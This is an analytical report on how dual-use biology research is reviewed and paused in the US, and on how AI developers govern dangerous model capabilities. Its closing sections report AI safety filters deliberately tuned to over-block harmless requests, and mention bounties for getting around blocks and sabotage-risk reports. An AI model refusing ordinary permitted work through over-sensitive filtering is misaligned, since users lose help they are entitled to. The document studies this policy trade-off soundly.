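These replies are weak evidence that the reviewers agreed. People who answer after reading a senior colleague's view may hide doubts they would have expressed if asked alone. If NIH had collected every reviewer's answer before sharing any, it would have known whether they disagreed.

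### The Boston University study

The Boston University dispute began with a question about who had funded the research. In October 2022, researchers there posted results on a virus that combined the original SARS-CoV-2 with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in the New York Times that the new virus killed 80 percent of the infected mice, while the original strain had killed all the infected mice in earlier research. A newspaper headline nevertheless announced a deadly new strain with an "80 percent kill rate".

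Emily Erbelding, an official at NIH's infectious-disease institute, said the university should have discussed the experiment with the agency in advance. If the experiment had met the definition in the 2017 framework, the institute could have sent it to HHS for review, she said in remarks quoted in Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*. The director of the Boston team replied that the team did not need to report the work because NIH had not paid for it. He admitted that the guidelines were not completely clear, calling it "a murky world", according to Offord, in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

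The researchers credited five NIH grants in their paper. Lauer (2022), the NIH official in charge of outside grants, wrote to the university about them, and Waters (2022), its head of research, replied that three of the five should not have been credited. One of those three had helped pay for a system for making variants of the virus, and the team used that system in the disputed experiment. Waters argued that the experiment neither arose directly from that grant nor fell within its scope. She thought the researchers were right to credit the other two of the five, which had paid for shared laboratory equipment.

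The disagreement was not over these facts but over whether a project counts as NIH-funded if NIH paid for the tools but not for the experiment. Under a narrow reading of "NIH-funded", a laboratory can build a system with federal money and then use it for riskier work without federal review. A broad reading would cover a great many projects, since nearly all university laboratories own something that NIH helped to buy. NIH itself was unsure. It told The Hill, for *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*, that it had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments and was examining whether its grant policy or the framework covered them.

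The experts Zimmer and Mueller interviewed also disagreed about whether the study deserved a federal review, regardless of who funded it. Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, thought it met the criteria. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider the risk particularly high, because the virus was already everywhere and had evolved well beyond the strains in the experiment. Both could be right, since a project can need a review and then pass it easily.

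The choice of baseline mattered here too. According to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*, the university said in a statement that the work was not gain-of-function research because the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus. But the hybrid was made from both the original virus and Omicron, which was milder, so a reviewer could equally have asked whether the hybrid was more dangerous than Omicron.

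Other scientists had done similar work without public criticism from NIH. A month earlier, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published a study of mice infected with coronaviruses carrying an Omicron spike. An FDA spokesperson told CBS News that the agency's own committees had decided the 2017 framework did not cover the study. She explained that the researchers were looking for ways to weaken the virus for vaccines. Inglesby, the biosecurity expert who had criticized Gryphon's assessment, replied that research should be judged by the result one could anticipate, whatever the researchers intend. His reading is closer to the framework's wording.

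A group at the University of Texas Medical Branch had altered coronaviruses in a similar way, partly with federal money. Zimmer and Mueller report that NIH would have reviewed the group's proposals but did not send them to HHS. Outside experts thought this work less risky because it mostly involved cells, not live animals.

Three similar lines of research were handled differently. An agency cleared one in-house, NIH screened another and did not refer it, and no federal reviewer saw the third beforehand. Some of this reflects real differences in risk, but much of it reflects who funded the work and who happened to notice it. Inglesby pointed out that nobody is in charge of searching published research for such experiments, so which ones attract attention is a matter of chance. *Nature* published the Boston study three months later. The study identified a mutation that might help explain why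 Omicron is milder (Achenbach, 2023, *Coronavirus 'chimera' made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly*).

### The 2025 list

The May 2025 executive order gave NIH a new definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and very little time to apply it. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, gave grantees until June 30 to search their own projects for such research. NIH would accept no requests for exceptions.

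NIH also searched its own records. According to a statement it posted on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office asked the infectious-disease institute for projects that "could potentially" meet the definition. The staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged did not actually meet the definition. NIH called this inappropriate, and Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. A final decision on each project would follow after the White House issued its new policy.

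Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, gave a very different account that July, drawing partly on reporting in *Science*, *Nature* and the Washington Post. NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and the group counted at least 22 that were for tuberculosis research. In a letter to the White House, Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The Post had found that his order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe.

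Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards were listed because of possible resistance to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive drugs or the immune system, and some were meant to weaken the bacterium. In a letter led by ASM, scientific societies objected that the paused research already received close scrutiny and that NIH was ignoring its own expertise.

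NIH could fund a project in April and suspend it in July because the rule had changed. But Memoli and the staff were working under the same order when they disagreed, so the change doesn't explain their disagreement. The staff were deciding whether each project *was* dangerous gain-of-function research, while Memoli wanted a list of every project that *might* be. His list would be longer even if everyone agreed about every project.

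Memoli's approach makes sense as a first step, because a broad screen misses less and a short pause does limited harm if a careful review follows soon. The staff's knowledge would then have been most useful in deciding which projects to review first. But the White House policy did not come out until July 2026, and even then NIH did not lift the hold. Any of the 40 projects still on hold by then had been waiting about a year, including studies that NIH's own reviewers had considered safe. Searches found no public count of how many have resumed, or of how many of the 172 NIH went on to suspend. Without the final decisions, nobody outside the agency can tell how often the staff's judgments were right.

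Jeffery Taubenberger, the acting director of NIH's infectious-disease institute, doubted that any definition would remove such disagreements. He said in an August 2025 podcast, quoted by U.S. Right to Know, that reasonable, well-informed people could disagree wherever one drew the line.

### Differences between institutions

Universities and companies make far more of these judgments than federal officials do. In spring 2024, 520 people in the United States, most of them with biosafety duties, answered at least part of a survey about the DURC policies and the 2017 framework. One question was whether their workplace also reviewed experiments that the DURC policies did not cover, and the share answering yes varied widely.

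| Workplace | Reviews experiments beyond the DURC policies |
|---|---|
| Academic | 52% |
| Government | 40% |
| Commercial | 28% |
| One biosafety or biosecurity specialist | 20% |
| Four specialists | 66% |
| Five or more specialists | 56% |

An experiment just outside the federal rules could therefore get a review at one institution but not at another. The size of the biosafety team seems to matter at least as much as the type of institution. One plausible reason is that a person working alone has little time for reviews that nobody requires. Another is that institutions with more hazardous research both hire more specialists and have more reason to look beyond the official list. The survey data are not enough to separate these explanations. The results also count respondents rather than institutions, so a large university with several respondents may be counted several times.

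Sixty-three respondents reported that their workplace conducted research that might generate an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, about one in five of those who answered yes or no. Another 44 did not know. NIH had referred only four projects to HHS by July 2025. Some of the 63 probably work at the same institutions, some of the research may have had other funders, and "might generate" is a looser test than "reasonably anticipated". Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many specialists read the definition more broadly than NIH did.

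Respondents had only moderate confidence in the rules. On a scale where 5 means extremely effective at reducing risk, they gave the DURC policy an average of 2.80 and the 2017 framework 2.65.

### Measuring agreement

Neither the cases nor the survey shows how often two competent reviewers would disagree about the same project. To find out, someone would have to ask several reviewers to assess the same projects separately, then compare their answers. Searches found no published study that does this for dual-use research.

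Such a study would need a better measure than the percentage of matching answers. Suppose two panels each sort the same 100 projects by whether they need a full review.

| | Panel B flags it | Panel B clears it |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel A flags it** | 10 | 10 |
| **Panel A clears it** | 10 | 70 |

The panels give the same answer on 80 projects, which sounds good. But each panel clears 80 percent of what it sees, so they would often match even if they picked projects at random. Both would flag a project 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and both would clear it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

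kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The panels' kappa here is 0.375, which is only 37.5 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Of the 30 projects that at least one panel flagged, both panels flagged only 10. Whether each of the other 20 needs a full review depends on which panel it goes to.

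Percent agreement is even more misleading when dangerous projects are rare, as they are in biology. If two panels each flag two projects out of 100 and have one in common, they agree on 98 percent of the projects. But each panel cleared one of the two projects the other flagged, and kappa is only about 0.49. A random sample would consist mostly of easy projects, so a useful study would include many borderline ones.

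A high kappa would not show that the panels were right. Two panels that overlook the same danger agree perfectly, and so might reviewers who all relied on the same incomplete letter from an applicant.

The closest measurement of consistency comes from ordinary grant review, which judges a proposal's quality rather than its danger. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers agreed so little that two ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than ratings of two different applications. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, although they all had the same instructions.

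This result probably overstates how much dual-use reviewers disagree. The applications were mostly strong, and it is harder to rank good proposals than to tell good ones from bad. Dual-use reviewers usually give a yes or no answer, and they could settle part of it by checking the old agent lists. But weighing benefits against risks looks more like the task in Pier's study, where reviewers turned strengths and weaknesses into a number. The 2026 policy has no list, so reviewers have to rely more on judgment and could well agree less.

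Discussion does not necessarily make judgments more consistent. In an earlier study of four mock NIH panels, Pier and colleagues (2017) found that members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, but that different panels agreed less. Each group seems to have settled on its own standard. The single federal panel that the 2026 policy requires avoids disagreement between panels, but its standard may still depend on who its first members are. The panel could test this with little extra work by occasionally splitting into two groups, giving both the same proposals, and comparing their answers before the groups confer.

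## How long reviews and rule changes take

Having two groups assess the same proposals would lengthen a review slightly, but the long waits in dual-use research have come from pauses on whole fields and from the government rewriting its rules. The official targets for a single project add up to a few months. Pauses and rewrites have taken years, and some projects could not get a decision until they were over.

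### Reviewing one project

The 2024 policy would have given a university 30 days to report that a project was in scope and 90 days to draft a risk mitigation plan. Federal reviewers would then have had 90 days, "to the extent practicable". If everyone used all the time allowed, the process would have taken six months, or seven if the university's two periods ran one after the other.

The U.S. Government kept the 90-day target and the escape clause in its 2026 policy, but the 90 days start only when the new panel receives the review materials. The university has no deadline for writing the full risk-benefit assessment, and the funding agency has none for deciding once it has the panel's recommendation. If the panel asks for more information, the researcher should supply it "in a timely manner", and the policy does not specify whether the 90 days are paused while the panel waits. A project's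 review could therefore take much longer than 90 days without anyone missing a target. Expedited reviews should take at most 30 days, but the agency head must first consult the White House science office and the national security adviser, and that consultation has no time limit either.

There is very little evidence of how long real reviews take. Of the four projects that HHS reviewed under the 2017 framework, only the two bird flu projects interrupted by the 2014 pause have useful dates. According to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, NIH referred them to HHS in 2018 and approved the release of funds in 2019. GAO also dates the HHS review to 2018, so the review took less than a year. But the researchers waited between 50 and 62 months from the start of the pause to the release of funds, including 38 months for the pause itself. The other 12 to 24 months cover the referral,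 the review and NIH's own decision, but the sources give only years, so we can't tell exactly how long each step took.

GAO's 2023 audit gives no dates for the third referral, except that HHS had reviewed it by September 2022. The fourth apparently came later. The other two projects were held up while the rules changed, so they can't be used to estimate how long an ordinary review takes. HHS could fix this by publishing the dates of each referral, recommendation and funding decision, which would reveal nothing about the experiments.

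The review changed the two bird flu projects, since NIH added the HHS group's suggestions to the awards before letting the work proceed. The group also concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. These results are useful, but the group produced them in less than a year, while the researchers had waited more than four years.

### The pause of 2014 to 2017

The funding pause on certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments began on October 17, 2014. It ended 1,159 days later, on December 19, 2017, with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

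Official sources count the affected projects differently. NIH gave GAO a figure of 21. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) counts 18 letters from NIH's infectious-disease institute to 14 institutions. Some institutions then received follow-up letters clarifying which of their projects the pause might cover. The Congressional Research Service could not establish which of 36 projects on an initial list ended up paused. The pause applied to particular experiments, and a grant often pays for several, so an affected project did not necessarily stop altogether.

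The head of a funding agency could exempt research from the pause if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. In a shorter briefing, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that 7 of the 18 projects and contracts (39 percent) received exemptions, which is a lot for an emergency clause. NIH may have been generous to projects it was already funding, or the pause may have been too broad. The second explanation has some support, because the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. If the other 11 projects waited the full 38 months, they lost about 35 project-years of the restricted experiments. This is an upper limit, since some of the grants would have ended anyway.

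In the first 19 of the 38 months, Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits, critics responded, and the NSABB made its recommendations in May 2016. Most of this time was spent on deliberation, which produced information nobody had in 2014, such as which changes to a flu virus matter most. Turning the advice into a procedure took the other 19 months. The White House published its guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted its framework 11 months later.

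After those last 19 months, HHS adopted nearly the same definition that the NSABB had recommended. HHS had to set up a review group, but it could have released the projects that clearly fell outside the definition as soon as the board recommended it. HHS was also the only department to create a review process under the White House guidance. Other agencies therefore had no approved way to fund such research, although only HHS reported funding any.

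### Six and a half years of rewriting

HHS asked the NSABB to re-examine the rules in January 2020. The table shows what happened over the next six and a half years.

| Period | Length | What happened | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to February 2022 | 25 months | The board's review stalled | Waiting |
| February 2022 to January 2023 | 11 months | The board studied the rules and drafted a report | Deliberation |
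| January 2023 to May 2024 | 16 months | The government wrote the 2024 policy | Deliberation and drafting |
| May 2024 to May 2025 | 12 months | Universities prepared to apply it | Planned preparation |
| May 2025 to July 2026 | 14 months | The government wrote a replacement | Politics, then unexplained |

The COVID-19 pandemic caused the longest delay. According to the minutes of its February 2022 meeting, the NSABB (2022) had not met since the pandemic began because its members were needed for pandemic research and response. The board then worked fairly quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) describes the 13 recommendations in the board's draft report, which included clearer definitions, a longer list of agents and oversight of privately funded research.

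Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, defended the slow pace in testimony to a Senate committee. She said that although the government wrote each policy in reaction to the threat that seemed most obvious at the time, each took years of work by interagency committees, outside experts and advisory boards. Her description is fair for 2022 to 2024, but it doesn't cover the 25 months in which the board did not meet.

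The 2024 policy was in doubt months before the executive order. On January 20, 2025, the new administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The earlier, March 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* noted that the 2017 framework would still apply until someone decided what to do with the 2024 policy. The decision came on May 5, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that universities had by then written plans and procedures to comply with it. Some of that work may still be useful, because the 2026 policy also requires a local review committee.

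The timing was a political choice. The administration could have objected to the policy in January, before universities spent another three and a half months preparing for it, or let it take effect while officials wrote a better one.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until September 2, 2025, to revise or replace the policy. The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, which is 441 days after the order and 321 days late. It became public eight days later, on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A lapse in federal funding may explain a few weeks of the delay, but it began on October 1, 2025, a month after the deadline.

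The final text doesn't explain the delay either. Its seven outcomes closely follow the seven in the order, with some additions, such as animals and plants alongside humans. The officials may have spent most of their time on the new parts: the signed attestations, the audits and the single federal panel. Searches found no evidence that they also commissioned a study like Gryphon's.

The policy requires the White House science office to review it at least every four years. The last full review took more than five years from the NSABB's assignment to the planned effective date, so the next one would have to start early to finish on time. Developers release new AI models every few months, so rules for them would go out of date much faster than the biology policy.

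### The rules in between

On May 7, 2025, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. The next day, it stopped accepting new applications for research that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, it told grantees that it would suspend existing projects of this kind at least until it had implemented a replacement policy. No other agency had issued instructions by May 9, although the Department of Agriculture did so later.

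It was less clear what to do about other dual-use research. A project could involve an agent on the old DURC list without meeting the order's definition. The older rules probably stayed in force for such a project, since the 2024 policy never came into use at NIH. But a university that wanted to be safe had to follow the old rules without knowing whether they applied.

Researchers can't fully use the 2026 policy yet. It set these deadlines, counted from July 20:

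| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | Agencies establish the federal panel |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions |
| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Universities have review committees and procedures in place |

Cobb counts the agencies' deadlines from the policy's release on July 28, which would make each eight days later. The first two have passed by either count, and searches found no sign of the guidance or the panel. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a web page that tracks new requirements for researchers, still told institutions to watch for the guidance. NIH had published guidance on another part of the same executive order, screening purchases of synthetic DNA, on November 13. Unlike a panel, guidance for universities is useless unless it is public, so the agencies probably missed the November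 deadline.

The policy is also inconsistent about when the guidance is due. Section 4 gives agencies 120 days to issue it to research institutions, while the opening section gives department and agency heads 180 days to "promulgate implementation guidance". Because the suspensions last until departments and agencies have "promulgated" that guidance, an agency could argue that it has until January 16. The White House must clear every agency's plan before it becomes final. The wording suggests that the suspensions last until *all* departments have issued their guidance. If so, a slow department could hold up NIH's projects even after NIH is ready.

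虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news site's article on the dispute over the new rules, reported in September that the 40 projects NIH paused in 2025 would stay suspended. By early December, most had waited about 17 months. That is roughly 57 project-years, more than the upper limit of project-years for the 11 projects that got no exemption in the earlier pause. The comparison is rough because projects differ in size, but the newer suspension has affected more work in less than half the time.

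NIH also ruled out exceptions to the suspension from the start, so researchers have no published procedure for restarting a suspended project if it becomes urgent for public health. The 2026 policy's expedited review could allow such restarts, but not until the review panel exists.

The projects will not restart as soon as the suspension is lifted, because NIH plans to process flagged projects under the new policy. The panel may therefore open with about 40 cases, ten times as many as HHS reviewed in seven and a half years. If it finished two a week, a hypothetical rate that would be fast for a new committee, it would complete about 25 reviews within the 90-day target, and the other 15 would be late. The last would take 20 weeks, with new proposals waiting behind it. The panel could shorten the average wait by taking the simplest cases first.

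A new proposal with no queue ahead of it might still not get an answer until mid-April 2027, nearly two years after the executive order. That would happen if the university used its full 180 days to set up its procedures and the panel then took its full 90.

### What delay costs and buys

The published evidence on the harm from these delays is mostly a list of projects that stopped, and it does not show what they would have found. In the Chinese article, critics object that tuberculosis, the subject of about half the suspended projects, spreads slowly and is treatable, and that other projects involve antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says in the same article that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Nobody can tell the intention from the policy, but the effect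 is plausible. A young scientist choosing a field in 2026 could reasonably avoid one in which NIH may suspend a grant for a year and a half without appeal. Lists of suspended projects would omit the work that such scientists never propose.

The usual reply is that a safeguard against an irreversible mistake has to cause delay. The government cannot recall a virus that has started a pandemic, and a pause of a few months or even a few years, which it can lift at any time, would do little harm by comparison.

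How small depends on the length of the wait and on what the review achieves. Take the invented vaccine experiment used earlier to illustrate net effect, which would prevent 2,000 expected deaths over ten years and add 1,500 from accidents and misuse. Suppose that the benefit begins when the experiment is done and comes evenly, at 200 lives a year. Delay is worthwhile if

share of risk removed × 1,500 > 200 × years of delay

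The delay from a 90-day review causes about 49 expected deaths. The review is justified if it removes just over 3 percent of the risk, which better training or an extra safety check might do. A 38-month delay causes about 633 expected deaths and has to remove 42 percent of the risk. A safety improvement that justifies a prompt review can therefore be too small to justify a slow one. Even a very long delay would be justified for an experiment with a small benefit and a real chance of causing a pandemic, though refusing the experiment would be better.

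The irreversibility argument also depends on learning something while the work is stopped, as in the model in *Technology Speed Limits*. A good deal was learned in the first half of the 2014 pause, but in the second half reviewers were mostly waiting for paperwork. Since May 2025, the government has designed a new procedure but has published no new estimate of how dangerous any of the suspended projects are.

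The risk of irreversible harm is also a much better reason for stopping some projects than others. It is strongest for research on a flu virus that might spread uncontrollably between people. It is weaker for most tuberculosis research, but still applies because a treatment-resistant strain would be harder to contain than the ordinary one. It hardly applies to an antibody study that does not alter a pathogen. Suspending all three kinds of research is tolerable for the few weeks it takes to sort the projects, but not for 17 months.

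A delay of this kind is easy to prolong because when officials issue guidance late, the suspension continues and harms the researchers rather than the officials. Lifting all suspensions automatically at the deadline would put pressure on the agencies, but it would be reckless for the most dangerous projects, which should stay suspended however late the guidance is. The government could instead let projects that NIH's own reviewers had considered safe resume if the agencies missed their deadline, while work on potential pandemic viruses waited for the panel.

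## How AI capabilities are reviewed now

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to do with a dangerous new model, under rules that they wrote and can change, whereas a biologist with a suspended grant has to wait for the government. Some researchers have tried to adapt biology's rules to AI, but this is difficult because those rules rely partly on properties of pathogens, such as host range (the species a pathogen can infect), that language models don't have.

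### Translating the seven categories

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) rewrote the seven DURC categories for large language models in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They saw nothing in DURC's definition that limits it to biology. The table shows simplified versions of three of their rewritten categories, each applied to two hypothetical projects.

| Effect in biology | Translation for language models | Dangerous project it catches | Ordinary project it also catches |
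|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Makes disinformation or cyberattacks more effective | Training a model to break into networks | Training a model to write more persuasively |
| Widens the range of hosts | Lowers costs, so that more people could misuse a model | Publishing a cheap copy of a hacking model | Making any model cheaper to run |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people more dependent on AI output | Replacing a hospital's safety checks with a chatbot | Making a popular model more useful |

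The translation in the last column is too broad to help reviewers decide where to look first. A laboratory can observe a change in host range, because the virus either infects a new species or doesn't. In the translation, the "hosts" are the people able to misuse a model, and their number grows whenever the price falls. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on language models and generative AI in general can count as DURC. The 2012 policy narrowed the biological categories with a list of 15 agents, but the translation has no such list.

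Narrower wording would work better. For example, "resists treatment" could become "gets malicious software past defenders' detectors". A tester can check for that, and most AI research doesn't do it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis valued the DURC label partly as a way to sort projects and partly as a political signal that language models matter to society as a whole. They did not propose to prohibit anything. They acknowledged that DURC rules work through government grants, which large AI developers don't need, and that the benefits of a model with no specific purpose are hard to estimate. Their practical recommendations, which have aged better than their categories, were standard tests for deliberate abuse, attempts by independent testers to provoke unintended harm, and publication of the results alongside the model.

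### Biological AI models

The categories apply much more directly to AI models that design proteins and genes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, lists the traits that a high-consequence pathogen would probably need. Most of them, such as transmissibility, virulence and resistance to medical countermeasures, are also on the government's list of seven outcomes. The review recommends that evaluators concentrate on capabilities linked to large-scale harm rather than treat everything a biological model generates as equally worrying. Predicting a protein's shape would then get less attention than designing an organism with hazardous properties. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that was then validated in the laboratory.

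Even a precise list of capabilities does not specify who is using the model. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both results can be right, because skill with laboratory equipment is hard to get from a chatbot. The reviewers therefore want evaluators to report separately how much a model helps novices, specialists and organized groups.

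According to Chan and colleagues, developers and policymakers have neither agreed on which capabilities create the greatest risks nor consistently applied a boundary. Chan and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, whose compilers assessed 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source, and there was no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it. Danger seems to have had little influence on how developers released these tools. The 2024 federal policy would have encouraged universities to assess such models, but its replacement dropped that advice.

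### Telling defenders first

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the program's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. A 2024 proposal, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, would apply the same custom to AI. A developer or outside researcher who discovered a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. Before the public learned of the capability, the coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to the agencies able to prepare a defense. For instance, if a developer found that an unreleased model was very good at attacking computer systems, the government and the company could first use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

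This scheme tries to reduce the harm from work that goes ahead, whereas the biology policies decide whether the work should go ahead at all. It therefore suits cyberattacks, where a repair may take days, better than pandemics, where a vaccine and the factories to make it take much longer. The scheme built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

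Developers have since tried something similar on their own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give an advantage to the people who protect computer systems. To extend that advantage, Anthropic has given its strongest model for cybersecurity to a small group of defenders first.

### The developers' own rules

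Anthropic published the first framework by an AI developer for severe risks in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer commits to further safeguards or review.

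Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research and has the most exact test. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

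Anthropic's own experts test the models and draft a risk report every three to six months. The report covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. For the lower weapons threshold, the safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and protection against theft of the model.

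OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with a Critical one also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can reject this advice, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act. These rules may not last long, since OpenAI admitted in August that they were outdated and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

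Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach. Its September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, among other dangers. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must judge the case adequate before the model's general release.

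Of these three sets of rules, only Anthropic's include a regular published weighing of benefits against risks. OpenAI's test considers only risk, requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the danger of severe harm. Anthropic's version has the same weakness as the third criterion in the 2017 biology framework, because it does not specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. Anthropic also publishes the weighing at regular intervals rather than with each release, so a model can come out between two reports. In that case, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

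Anthropic also lets itself compare its models with other developers' models. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Its current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued.

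This is the net-effect question again, and here the answer can be misleading. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one of them. Withdrawing any single model would barely change the risk, so each company can correctly conclude that its own net effect is close to zero, even though withdrawing all three would remove the risk. Anthropic's rules partly address this. Its reports must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, and both the board and the trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the comparison with competitors. But these rules can't solve the whole problem, because that would require the three companies to act together or a government to intervene.

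The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, by contrast, preferred that the company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not keep. GovAI has a point about honesty, but the episode shows how little a voluntary commitment binds a company when keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas the government took six and a half years to rewrite the biology rules. The faster pace is a great improvement, provided that the revisions follow the evidence and not the company's convenience.

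### Decisions under these rules

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted safeguards against dangers they had not confirmed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at that time allowed a release with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news item, that by December the company was planning as though any new model could pose a High risk.

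NIH's leadership followed the same principle that year when it paused every project that *might* be dangerous gain-of-function research. Precaution is much easier to defend when it takes the form of a filter, because a false alarm does less harm. A tuberculosis researcher lost a year or more of work to the NIH pause, while Opus 4 still went on sale and its users lost some answers about biology.

It has become harder to show that a model is safe by showing that it lacks dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as if the threshold might apply.

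Later that year Anthropic split a single model into two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, announced that anyone could use Fable 5, but a less capable model would answer requests on some dangerous topics. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, at first only for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable's filters too sensitive so that it could release the model quickly, and they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

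Filters that trigger in 5 percent of sessions can produce many false alarms. If one session in 100,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, the filters interrupt about 5,000 harmless sessions for each attempt they catch. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent in August while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how much more misuse gets past the filters.

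In November, Anthropic kept its arrangement of offering one underlying model with two levels of access. Everyone can use it as Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). No biology policy has anything quite like this, because a reviewer can't approve a virus for some purposes and block it for others.

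The split also exposes a gap in Anthropic's thresholds. The company restricted Mythos largely because of what it could do in cyberattacks, but none of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so none required the restriction. SARS-CoV-2, an obvious danger, had earlier fallen outside the official trigger list in the DURC policies.

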